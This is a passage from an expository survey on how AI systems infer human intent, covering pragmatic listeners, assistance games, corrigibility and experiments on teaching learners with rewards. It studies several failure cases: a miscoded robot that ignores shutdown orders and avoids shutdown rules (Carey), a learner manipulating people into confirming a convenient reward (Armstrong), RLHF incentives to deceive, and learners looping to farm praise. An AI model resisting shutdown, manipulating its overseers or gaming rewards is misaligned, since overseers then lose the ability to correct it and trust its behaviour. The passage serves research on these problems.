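*H* is the number of patches the speaker has in mind. $U_{\text{present}}$ is the reward the listener can expect in the visible patch, and $U_{\text{future}}$ is the average expected reward over patches that neither the speaker nor the listener has seen.

When speakers considered only the current patch (*H* = 1), they often gave instructions, or exaggerated descriptions that worked for that patch. Once *H* was above 2, they used only descriptions, which were more truthful the further ahead they looked. A pragmatic listener who knew *H* did better on future patches than a literal one. But when the speaker was thinking of one patch and the listener assumed more, the listener drew general lessons from advice about a single mushroom and did worse than a literal listener. Estimating *H* along with the rewards avoided this harm but led to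 more cautious conclusions. This result is encouraging, though the test was easy because the simulated speaker always behaved according to the listener's formula.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human*, proved something more general about this risk. They consider any situation in which a person and a robot share the same payoff *U*. Person $H_0$ simply does the task, and robot $R_0$ responds as well as possible to such a person. Person $H_1$ adapts to that robot, for example by choosing actions that are easy to learn from, and does at least as well with it as $H_0$ did. Robot $R_1$ responds as well as possible to $H_1$. Then

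$$U(H_0, R_1) \le U(H_0, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_1)$$

The first step holds because $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$, the second because $H_1$ is defined to do at least as well as $H_0$ with $R_0$, and the third because $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$. So a robot that mistakes ordinary behaviour for teaching never does better than one that fails to recognise teaching. The proof doesn't determine how large the difference is, so the robot that assumes teaching can still be the better choice if most people are teaching. However, the robot that took behaviour at face value also did better on Milli and Dragan's data from human demonstrators.

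Milli and Dragan show that making a robot's model of people more accurate can make the robot worse at inferring what they want. In a kitchen version of their counterexample, three people want their plates in the sink, and one of them tells the robot "anywhere is fine". Six want them in the dishwasher, and two of those say the same. An accurate model therefore has each group saying it a third of the time. If the robot also believes that the two wishes are equally common, it will give the dishwasher a 50% probability when it hears "anywhere is fine". A less accurate model, in which the sink group still says it a third of the time but the dishwasher group says it two-thirds of the time, gives 67%, which is the true share among the three who said it. The less accurate model gets the right answer because its error cancels the robot's mistaken belief about how common each wish is. A developer who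 tests only how well a model predicts what people say could therefore choose the one that is worse at inferring what they want.

In *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied a teacher and a learner who keep adjusting to each other until nothing changes. They proved that slight differences between the two in what they consider likely, or in which messages they think fit which meanings, change the results only slightly. Models that stop after one or two rounds of adjustment, as most practical ones do, are much more sensitive to a wrong estimate of the other party. The proof also doesn't cover larger errors, such as mistaking a remark about tonight's plates for a rule about all plates.

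### How much a learner may reinterpret

If a written reward function is only evidence of what its author wanted, the rest of the program could be too. Wentworth suggests that an AI system could treat its own source code as a message. Suppose a programmer types a plus sign instead of a minus, so that a kitchen robot earns points for broken plates. If the robot considered why anyone would write that line, it might conclude that the line was a mistake and act on what the programmer meant. It would need to be able to inspect and change its own program. Wentworth hopes that if the code and the system's model of people start out "close enough" to right, the system would correct the remaining errors in both. Wentworth calls the set of starting points from which this works a basin of convergence.

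In the essays that make up *Pointing at Normativity*, Abram Demski makes a similar demand, based on how people learn a language. Children learn correct usage from speakers who make mistakes. Grammar books are incomplete, and even a fluent speaker's judgement can be wrong, so nothing a child hears or reads is the final authority on usage. Demski wants machines to learn values in the same way. No piece of feedback should count as final, and the system should be able to reinterpret all of it later. A system might begin by taking comments literally, learn from further feedback that people usually mean more, and then reinterpret the old comments accordingly.

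Standard training does not allow for this. Once a rating has changed a model's weights, a better understanding of that rating can't change its effect unless the developer has kept the data and trains again. Demski's first design, offered as a proof of concept, has a similar flaw. It translates each piece of feedback into a fixed update, which Demski named as probably its most significant problem. A system that learns how to interpret feedback also needs some way to judge its interpretations, and that can be wrong too, which creates a regress. Demski's answer is to let lessons learned at one level carry over to the others. It is doubtful that people can give much useful feedback at the higher levels, since it is far easier to notice a misplaced plate than to find the flaw in a method for learning how to learn from complaints about it.

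Demski objected that Wentworth's proposal builds in one particular model of communication, which the system may never get beyond. Letting the system reinterpret its own code might in principle solve this, but Demski thought it would be very difficult. Wentworth largely agreed, and added that there was essentially no theory of how a system could get beyond its first model of communication.

A system that can reinterpret everything has a different weakness. If it starts outside the basin, it has no fixed assumptions to fall back on, as Wentworth acknowledges in the discussion under the post. For example, suppose the robot comes to believe that the man would complain about plates in the sink no matter what he wanted, perhaps because he likes to tease it. His complaints are then equally probable under every hypothesis about his wishes, so by Bayes' rule they can't correct the robot's beliefs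 about what he wants.

A developer could protect some signals from reinterpretation, for instance with an off switch that works whatever the robot thinks its owner meant by pressing it. Any mistake in how the developer defined those signals would be permanent, which is what Demski wants to avoid. This seems worth the risk for an off switch, because stopping a kitchen robot by mistake usually does little harm. It is harder to defend for a long list of rules about what people value, where mistakes are more likely and more harmful.

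Wentworth writes that the idea "solves basically none of the core problems of alignment". A system would still need a good enough model of people, and goals that survive when it builds its successor. Wentworth considers the biggest obstacle to be what alignment researchers call a pointer to human values, a way of specifying what in the world the system's guesses are supposed to be about. Bob never faced this problem because he knew from the rules that the answer was one of three objects, but nobody can give a robot a complete list of the things a person might want. Assistance games, in which a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows at first, leave most of these problems unsolved. Wentworth thinks a communication prior would add some tolerance for error. Researchers could measure that tolerance in toy models by introducing one mistake at a time into the model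 of the speaker and checking whether the system still recovers what the speaker meant.

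## Cooperative games between a person and a machine

A pragmatic listener interprets one message at a time, but a man and a robot may work together in a kitchen for an hour, and almost everything he does affects both the dishes and the robot's beliefs about what he wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a game that covers the whole interaction, now usually called an assistance game. According to the retrospective *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, the proposal addressed problems with a simpler plan discussed at the time, which was to infer a reward function for human values from a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximise it.

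### The rules of the game

Formally, an assistance game is a list of ingredients:

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

- *S* is the set of states the world can be in, such as which plates are dirty and where they are.
- $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions open to the person and to the robot.
- *T* gives the probability of each next state, depending on the current state and both actions.
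- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. One of them, θ, describes what this person wants.
- *R* gives the reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ.
- $P_0$ is the probability of each starting state and each θ, which both players know.
- γ makes later rewards count for less.

Chance picks a starting state and a θ. The person sees θ and the robot doesn't. At every step both see the state, both act, and both receive the same reward. The robot's choices can depend on the states and actions so far, but not on the rewards, which might give θ away. The two players do well if their policies make the expected total large:

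$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

Because the person and the robot share the reward, both benefit when the robot learns θ, so neither needs a separate goal of teaching or learning. The game also avoids an odd consequence of plain inverse reinforcement learning. If a robot adopted the reward function of a man who wants coffee every morning, it would try to get coffee for itself, whereas in the game it tries to get coffee for him.

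In these games, a sentence is an action like any other, though it usually changes little besides the robot's beliefs. One criticism, from the website Meaning Labs, is that the approach relies on behaviour, while people align with one another through a shared language of reasons and values. This is a fairer criticism of the published examples than of the definition, which allows any action. The examples rarely include speech, and one explicitly assumes that the person can't or won't say what she wants. They still help explain explicit communication, because they isolate what a robot must assume before any deliberate signal, spoken or not, can change its beliefs.

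### Why an expert's performance can be a poor lesson

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show with a small example that the best way to do a task may not be the best way to teach it. In it, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot starts out treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The person goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

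If θ is 0.49, she very slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects expert behaviour would conclude that θ is below 0.5. The average over that range is 0.25, so the robot would make 90 staples and expect them to be worth 67.5, when they are really worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50 in total. She loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

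This trade pays off for a range of preferences. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ) in total, and one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51, so the mixed demonstration wins once θ reaches 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry it keeps winning up to 51/92. The expert would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. In the general notation of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, there are games in which

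$$\mathrm{br}(\mathrm{br}(\pi^E)) \neq \pi^E$$

where $\pi^E$ is the expert's policy and br(π) is the best response to π, the policy that does as well as possible when the other player follows π. Even if the robot expects an expert, the person shouldn't always behave like one. Making one of each is a pedagogic action, one that she chooses partly to inform the learner.

They then tested the idea on simulated maps with 500 random settings of the rewards. The expert demonstrator went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where that spot was. The teaching demonstrator also tried to pass the map's features in roughly the proportions that the robot would expect from someone with those rewards, so in the illustrated example it visited the second-best area too. Robots that learned from the teacher inferred the reward function more accurately and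 later lost less reward. The teaching worked best when the robot assumed that its demonstrator was somewhat unreliable. A robot that assumes random behaviour learns nothing from it, and one that assumes perfection can't distinguish between the many reward functions that share the same best path. A program played the demonstrator, so the test shows that this teaching works on this kind of learner, but not that people teach this way.

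### A robot that nobody can correct

In the office example, the person could work around the robot's false assumption that she was ignoring it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes a game with no workaround. ("Corrigible" means open to correction.) The game starts with one block on top of another. The person adds a block, and then the robot adds one. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall L, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns a point and each misplaced block loses one.

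A literal robot assumes that the person places her block as if she were working alone. If she wants the wide shape, she must put it at the side. If she wants the L, either position is equally good, so the robot expects the side half the time. Let *b* be the probability that the robot gives the wide shape beforehand. When a perfectly reliable person puts her block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{wide} \mid \text{side}) = \frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1-b) \times \tfrac12} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

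Lazarski and Fisac call this an inference ceiling, because a less reliable person would shift the robot's belief even less. If *b* is 0.25, the ceiling is 0.5/1.25, or 0.4. The robot still assigns the L a higher probability, so it puts its own block on top and completes the L. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot assigns the L a probability of 1 and adds the side block to finish it, so she gets the L whatever she does. The same happens whenever *b* is below one third, because the ceiling is then below one half.

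The general formula shows where the problem comes from. If *k* actions are equally good for the goal she has and *m* for a rival goal, and the *k* actions are all among the *m*, then after any of them the robot's probability for her goal can't exceed

$$\frac{m\,b(\theta^*)}{m\,b(\theta^*) + k\,b(\theta')}$$

where $b(\theta^*)$ and $b(\theta')$ are the starting probabilities of her goal and the rival. When *m* and *k* are equal, the robot learns nothing at all. It isn't stubborn in any ordinary sense. Its model of people simply contains no action that would be a sensible choice only for someone who wanted the wide shape. Saying "the wide one, please" would solve the problem, but only if the developer had given the robot a model in which people say such things for a reason.

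### How teaching removes the ceiling

Lazarski and Fisac add two layers of reasoning. The person now predicts how a literal robot would respond to each of her actions and picks the action that leads to the better result. The real robot expects her to reason this way and interprets her action accordingly.

With *b* at 0.25, and a literal robot that usually but not always picks the block it thinks better (β = 1 in the softmax formula), the person's expected points are as follows:

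| What she wants | Her block at the side | Her block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Tall L | 1.20 | 1.76 |

For a person working alone, both positions were equally good for the L. With the literal robot helping, the top is better, because a block there leaves the robot certain, while a block at the side leaves it nearly as likely to get its own block wrong as right. So someone who wants the L should start on top, and someone who wants the wide shape should start at the side. A pragmatic robot that knows this takes a block at the side as a sign of the wide shape. Its confidence in that shape approaches certainty as the person becomes more reliable. For a fairly reliable person, with a β of 5, it rises from 0.25 to about 0.86, and the robot adds the second side block.

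This solution requires each goal to have best teaching actions that it shares with no other goal. The person must also be able to signal the goal without preventing the pair from scoring as well as if the robot had known it from the start. The office game meets neither condition, because it has infinitely many values of θ but only three actions, and because the mixed demonstration slightly lowers the person's reward. Lazarski and Fisac prove that when both conditions hold, one round of this reasoning produces the best possible pair of policies for the rest of the game. Finding them takes a number of steps proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions on each side.

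The literal robot that the person imagines must also make occasional mistakes. A flawless robot that started with *b* below one third would complete the L whatever she did, so neither of her actions would look better to her and neither could become a signal. If the robot makes mistakes only very rarely, the difference between her options is tiny, and she has to choose extremely carefully for her action to signal anything. Real people might not notice such a small difference.

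*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) shows the same reasoning over several turns in an earlier cooking simulation, where a simulated person and robot prepare a meal without the person naming the recipe. In one scenario she wants soup, but the robot expects salad. On her second turn she waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that assumes she is ignoring it fails to work out the recipe, while a pragmatic robot infers soup because someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which solved larger games of this kind exactly, also found people waiting purely as a signal, although waiting would be a poor choice for someone cooking alone.

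With four possible recipes and a β of 5, the pragmatic pair in Fisac and colleagues' simulation cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for standard inverse reinforcement learning. With a much more erratic person (β = 1), the figures were 29% and 24%, so the method helps little when people's choices are mostly noise. The simulated person also behaved exactly as the robot assumed. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that real pairs could settle on different conventions. Lazarski and Fisac suggest that what a person would do alone can serve as a shared starting point, much as the literal meanings of words did in Alice and Bob's game.

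### Learning first and acting later

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the usual approach, inferring a reward function and then acting on it, as a special case of the assistance game that has a learning phase followed by a deployment phase. They prove that a robot in deployment does best by planning for the average of the reward parameters it still considers possible, because it receives no more evidence. If the man says during deployment that his dishwasher is working again, the remark has no effect.

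In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that an assistant would satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning does. The assistant does better because it uses one policy both to learn and to act, which lets it weigh gathering information against its other possible actions.

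In a cooperative game, the robot should ask a question when the answer is worth more than the interruption. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that a man wants his plates in the dishwasher and a 40% chance that he wants them in the sink. The right place earns 10 points, the wrong one earns nothing, and interrupting him loses 1 point. Acting on its best guess earns 6 points on average and asking earns 9, so the robot should ask. If it were already 95% sure, guessing would earn 9.5 on average, so it should not interrupt him. A system that aims only to learn an accurate reward function has no reason to make this comparison, and may ask about things that don't affect the current task. The robot can also scrape the plates first, which is useful either way, and watch where he puts the next one. It can put off any step that would be hard to undo until it knows more.

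Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a robot that asks what the button with the steam symbol does and tries making coffee under guidance, even if the first cups are undrinkable. The person explains the steps and shows it where the spare coffee is. Standard inverse reinforcement learning doesn't model these interactions because it treats the robot as a passive observer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, add that RLHF gives an assistant incentives to deceive its user. A game in which both pursue a goal that only the user knows is meant to remove those incentives.

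### Learning both policies online

Finding the best policies is difficult even when the person and the robot cooperate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplified the problem by proving that the robot's current belief about θ contains everything it needs from the past. This turns the game into a planning problem for a single decision-maker, with one hidden state for each combination of a world state and a θ. Such problems are still intractable in general. The solution also assumes that the person and the robot agreed on their policies before the person found out what she wanted, which doesn't happen with real users.

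Ananthakrishnan and colleagues drop that agreement and let the two players learn over *T* rounds. In each round the person sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees only her action and responds, and both receive a reward. The measure of failure, called assistance regret, compares them with the best fixed pair of policies that anyone could have picked with hindsight:

$$\text{Regret} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)})$$

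Here α is the fraction of the best possible total that the players aim to reach. With ten possible preferences and five actions on each side, there are about 30 billion pairs of policies, so checking them all is impractical. The algorithms instead use a kind of diminishing returns. Each of the person's actions brings one response from the assistant, and she picks the combination that best suits her preference. The more good combinations she already has, the less another one adds. Known methods for problems with this structure can guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best total.

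The new algorithms reach that 63% with regret that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds, so playing 10,000 times as many rounds cuts the average shortfall per round tenfold. If the players share a code beforehand that links sequences of the person's actions to the assistant's policies, regret grows only as about $T^{1/2}$, and the same tenfold reduction takes only 100 times as many rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that randomised algorithms could efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

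These are the first efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games with proven guarantees, but the person has to follow an algorithm too, one that rarely changes its policy, so that the assistant has time to adapt. The assistant also sees the reward after each round, which the original game doesn't allow. The person's preferences can change over time, but not in response to what the assistant has done, so the guarantees don't cover someone who gradually comes to like the way a robot stacks plates.

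### When the person isn't teaching

All the gains from pragmatic reasoning depend on people teaching. Milli and Dragan, whose proof favours a literal robot when the robot may have misjudged its user, also examined demonstrations from 60 online workers. Each worker moved through a grid towards a goal, and each of three tile colours was either harmless or took away two points. Workers in one group earned money only for their own points. Workers in the other group learned that somebody would watch their demonstration and then play a similar game, and that this person's points would be added to theirs. A robot had to guess from each demonstration which colours were harmless.

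The pragmatic robot did worse than the literal one even with people who were trying to teach, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. It did better with simulated teachers who followed its model exactly, so the real teachers must have departed from the model. This was partly because the teaching model described only 70% of the people trying to teach better than the literal model did. In simulations, a mixture like this reduced the pragmatic robot's accuracy to 90% and barely affected the literal robot's, but the pragmatic robot would still have done better. Giving the pragmatic robot a model that blended both kinds of behaviour didn't help. Milli and Dragan concluded that people also depart from the model in ways nobody had identified, and that these departures harm the literal robot's performance less.

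Lazarski and Fisac reply that even if the model of the person is inaccurate, a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do and so gives them more control over the result. Their block game shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a quarter of people want the wide shape, the robot knows this, and everyone acts reliably. The pairs then build the right shape this often:

| | Person acts as if alone | Person teaches |
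|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 75% | 75% |
| Pragmatic robot | 62.5% | 100% |

The literal robot gets its 75% by building the L for everybody. The pragmatic robot makes mistakes with people who want the L but aren't teaching, because half of them happen to start at the side. On average, it does better than the literal robot once more than a third of people teach. But Lazarski and Fisac's point is about control rather than averages. Anyone who knows how the pragmatic robot interprets blocks can get it to build either shape, whereas a person who wants the wide shape has no way to get it from the literal robot.

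This reply is convincing for a robot that someone uses every day, since its owner can see how it reacts and adjust. It is much weaker for training data, because a person who films chores for a robotics company never sees what the robot learned and so can't learn its conventions. Lazarski and Fisac also tested their method only in simulation, so their argument doesn't explain Milli and Dragan's results with real people. Milli and Dragan instead suggest building simpler robots that people find easier to teach.

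### When the reward function contains a mistake

A robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to obey an order to stop, because the order gives it information about θ. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how one programming error can remove that reason. In Carey's game, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, which are equally likely, and tells the robot what to do. In one case out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, making the formula 2 + 52θ.

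The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and 54 if θ is 1. Both values are higher than the safe action's, so it takes the risk whatever the person recommends. In the 5% of cases where θ is 1 and the error is present, the true result is −50. This lowers the average score by 2.5 points, more than the game can ever award, so no strategy gives the person a positive expected score. Letting her order a shutdown after the robot has started doesn't help. The robot receives the order, but its model implies that nobody would want to stop at either value of θ, so it can only interpret the order as an uninformative slip.

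A hard-coded rule to obey shutdown orders restores a positive score of 0.9, as long as the robot can't avoid the situations in which the rule applies. If the faulty robot can avoid them, it does, and the loss returns. Carey also tried rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes even a correctly programmed robot switch itself off. A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have received works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers its total reward, but fails if avoiding the switch slightly raises it.

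Carey explains that earlier theorems about obedient robots don't cover these cases because they assume the robot's beliefs about θ are correct. *Human Control* (2023) later gives four conditions that together ensure a robot in such a game shuts down when it should. The robot must be certain of the person's hidden preferences, control whether it shuts down, and know everything else the person observes, and the person must never request a needless shutdown. These conditions may not all be necessary, but they are demanding, and a robot already certain of what the person wanted would seldom need an order.

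Carey chose payoffs that make failure severe, so the examples prove that such failures are possible but don't show how common they are. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* also finds that obedience in these games depends heavily on the assumptions, though it adds that an approximately corrigible robot might still avoid the worst outcomes. Both works strengthen the case for protecting an off switch from reinterpretation.

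### When the machine can influence what it learns

A robot that learns from what people say might try to change what they say. In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), Stuart Armstrong argues that a system whose goal depends on what it learns has an incentive to learn something convenient. If it models people as perfectly rational and can manipulate them, it could force someone to confirm whichever reward function is easiest to satisfy. For example, suppose a customer's answer determines whether a delivery robot's goal is "home" or "office", and home is closer. The robot then benefits from pressuring the customer to say "home".

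Paul Christiano and another commenter, jessicata, replied under the post that this isn't how an assistance game works. The true θ is fixed before the robot acts, and words are evidence about it. By Bayes' rule, the robot can't expect any of its actions to shift its beliefs in a chosen direction. In jessicata's example, the robot thinks there is a 40% chance that a man likes heroin. The drug is worth 5 to him if he does and −5 if he doesn't. The robot expects him to report his taste correctly 80% of the time, whether or not he has had the drug. Giving him the drug has an expected value of −1 and provides no extra information, so the robot doesn't do it.

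Armstrong answered that the problem returns if the robot has a bad model of people. If a robot assumes that people are always rational, and someone at gunpoint says he is perfectly happy, the robot may conclude that he enjoys being threatened. Christiano agreed that it is very difficult to specify how people's words relate to their preferences.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues later made the objection precise in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020). A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the learner's actions can reveal but not alter. It is *unriggable* if the reward function the learner ends up with is, on average, the same whatever policy it follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse doesn't always hold.

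They illustrate this with a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what the parent she asks says. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals an existing fact that she can't influence. If she knows that her mother would say "banker" and her father "doctor", she can rig the process by asking her mother. If each parent is independently equally likely to give either answer, she can't make banking more likely by choosing whom to ask, but her choice may still change the outcome.

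That remaining influence can matter. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the two rewards. Each reward still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the program is rewarded when its own side loses, and losing on purpose is far easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues also describe a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable, based on counterfactuals (what would have happened under different circumstances).

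By this standard, the formal assistance game is safe because chance fixes the person's preferences, θ, before the first move, but a product that only tries to get users to say they are satisfied is not safe. A developer who wants a system to heed people's words therefore has to treat those words as evidence of what people want rather than as the definition of success. Even then, *CIRL wireheading* points out that a system that can tamper with its own sensors might corrupt the evidence.

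Fixing θ in advance answers Armstrong's objection, but it assumes people have a complete θ for a machine to discover, and they may not. *learning known information when the information is not* argues that people have partial models in which their preferences are clear, and that any "true" reward function has to be constructed from these. In *The assistive multi-armed bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied a milder version of this problem, in which a person learns what she likes by trying things while a robot sees only what she picks. They found that a person who does better alone doesn't necessarily do better with the robot's help. With the robot, she can gain more by choosing in a way that shows it how much she enjoyed each option.

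## Experiments on how people teach machines

Pragmatic listeners and assistance games depend on assumptions about what people mean when they respond to a machine. Researchers can check those assumptions by giving people a machine to teach and recording what they do. Some of the most informative experiments let teachers respond only with a slider or a set of buttons that ran from punishment to reward. People used these controls to send several kinds of message, and the learners often missed them.

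### Trainers who reward the next step

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The kitchen contained flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray, and had about 10,000 possible states. Sophie used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward each action will eventually lead to and picks the action with the highest estimate. At any moment the trainer could use the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1, and could click on an object to show that the reward was about it. The instructions said that trainers could only give feedback, not tell Sophie what to do.

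Many trainers tried to tell Sophie what to do anyway. The clearest sign is that 15 of the 18 trainers rewarded an empty bowl or tray on a shelf in front of the robot. An empty bowl on a shelf is not an achievement, so the reward can only mean something like "use this next". Eight trainers aimed fewer than half of their object-specific rewards at the object Sophie had used last.

The algorithm could not interpret such a message. The software logged which object the trainer had clicked, but Sophie learned from every reward as if it rated the whole situation. A reward that meant "pick up the bowl" therefore reinforced whatever the robot had just done. Trainers noticed that clicking on objects "did not seem to be working", and many stopped doing it. The last part of their training sessions, viewed alone, would show little sign that they had wanted to point at things.

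Trainers also seem to have used rewards as encouragement. On average 69.8% of their rewards were positive, and most trainers gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly. Several said they thought it would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people may have felt ignored when they punished Sophie, because it didn't visibly react. Either way, a learner that interprets rewards literally will treat encouragement after a poor attempt as approval of that attempt. All but one of the trainers still managed to teach the task despite these misreadings.

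### How a learner can profit from praise

Worse things can happen when a learner treats praise as the goal. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues had people train a virtual dog on a three-by-three grid. The dog starts at the bottom left, and its house is at the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are garden. The teacher responds to each step on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), nothing (0) and praise (0.5) to treats (1).

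Suppose a teacher praises every step along the path towards the house, scolds every step onto a garden tile, and praises the dog for leaving the garden. The dog can then walk in a circle:

| Step | Where the dog goes | Response | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up the path | Praise | 0.5 |
| 2 | Up the path | Praise | 1.0 |
| 3 | Right, along the path | Praise | 1.5 |
| 4 | Down, into the garden | Scolding | 1.0 |
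| 5 | Down, still in the garden | Scolding | 0.5 |
| 6 | Left, back to the start | Praise | 1.0 |

The dog is back where it began and has gained a point, so it can go round again for another. Such a loop is called a positive reward cycle. If a learner values a reward one step later at γ times its present worth, a loop is worth walking when

$$F(s_0,a_0,s_1)+\gamma F(s_1,a_1,s_2)+\dots+\gamma^n F(s_n,a_n,s_0)>0$$

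Here *F* is the teacher's response to a step from one tile to the next, and the last step returns to the first tile.

If the teacher gives treats when the dog enters the house, the direct route earns 2.5 points. When training lasts ten steps a day, the dog can walk one circle before going in and earn 3.5. Without a time limit, a dog that cares enough about later rewards never goes in, because entering the house ends the praise.

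A learner that treats feedback as comments on its actions avoids this trap. It considers every behaviour π* that the teacher might want and asks how well each one explains the responses so far:

$$P(\pi^* \mid h) \propto P(\pi^*)\prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Here *h* is the history of the training, and $f_i$ is the teacher's response to action $a_i$ on tile $s_i$. Praise is likely if the action belongs to the behaviour the teacher wants, and scolding is likely if it doesn't. After the six steps in the table, this learner concludes that up, up and right are correct and that turning down into the garden is wrong. Hearing the same praise again would make the learner more confident, but it has no reason to go round the garden to collect more praise.

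A teacher can also keep a reward-maximizing learner from repeating a loop to collect rewards, by rewarding little except arrival at the house and punishing steps in the wrong direction. Simulated teachers that did this successfully taught every kind of learner that Ho and colleagues tried. Human teachers could therefore have taught any of them by using rewards as incentives.

### What human teachers did

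Very few people used rewards that way. In the first experiment, 39 online workers each responded to 24 single steps, each taken by a different dog. Thirty-six of them gave responses that contained at least one positive reward cycle, and the circle in the table earned 1.20 points on average. Most also believed that a dog would find such a cycle worthwhile, since 35 said it would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier analysis of the same data, found only one person whose responses looked designed for a reward-maximising learner.

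Nearly half of the 39 teachers praised any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house, which neither theory had predicted. A dog could collect that praise forever by pacing back and forth. These teachers may have been trying to teach "stay on the path" before the rest of the task, or they may have expected the dog to understand what a path is.

Ho and colleagues tested whether people treat praise as a message but a biscuit as a reward. They gave 40 people a scale with only physical responses, from a shock to a biscuit, and another 40 a scale with only spoken ones. The responses of 36 people in one group and 35 in the other contained positive reward cycles. These teachers apparently gave biscuits and praise for much the same reason.

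Cycles would matter less if teachers stopped praising the dog once it knew the way. In the next experiment, 37 people taught one dog whose progress followed a script. On the eighth day it walked the circle, and people's responses still added up to 0.67 points on average. For another 41 people, who watched seven perfect days before the dog walked the circle, the average was 0.19, not reliably different from zero. People do reduce their praise, but slowly, and they were still rewarding correct steps at the end.

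The most telling experiments used dogs that actually learned from the feedback. Ho and colleagues ran three versions with 180 people in each. Some dogs treated the feedback as reward to maximise, and others treated it as comments on their actions. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but the dogs that treated feedback as comments were much more likely to go on into the house. The reward-maximising dogs often stayed outside and collected praise. Their teachers could see this but didn't praise them any less for the steps along the way. The result was similar when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

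The dogs that planned ahead were generally better at maximising reward, but people had less success teaching them than teaching the dogs that learned by trial and error. A developer who makes a learner better at maximising reward without changing how it interprets feedback could therefore make it harder to teach.

These results don't fully settle whether the teachers intended their praise as a message or wanted to offer incentives and failed to notice the loop. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Social is special* that designing incentives without loopholes takes a lot of planning. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* offers more direct evidence about intentions. In its experiments, people expected a harmless punishment that conveyed a message to work as well as a harmful one. Whichever the teachers intended, a learner that maximises people's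 praise will often fail to learn what they are teaching.

Treating praise as information also helps explain why its effects can continue after the praise stops. Ho and colleagues describe a student, Allen, whose mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences. Allen keeps writing that way after he graduates and the mentor no longer reads his work, because the praise has changed his idea of good writing. If he had done it only for the praise, he would have stopped once the praise ended.

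### Praise that depends on what the learner did before

Even a learner that treats praise as a comment can misunderstand it. Suppose a robot used to leave dirty plates on the floor, and today it puts them in the sink. Its owner wants them in the dishwasher, but he says "good" because the sink is better than the floor. The robot would misunderstand him if it concluded that plates belong in the sink.

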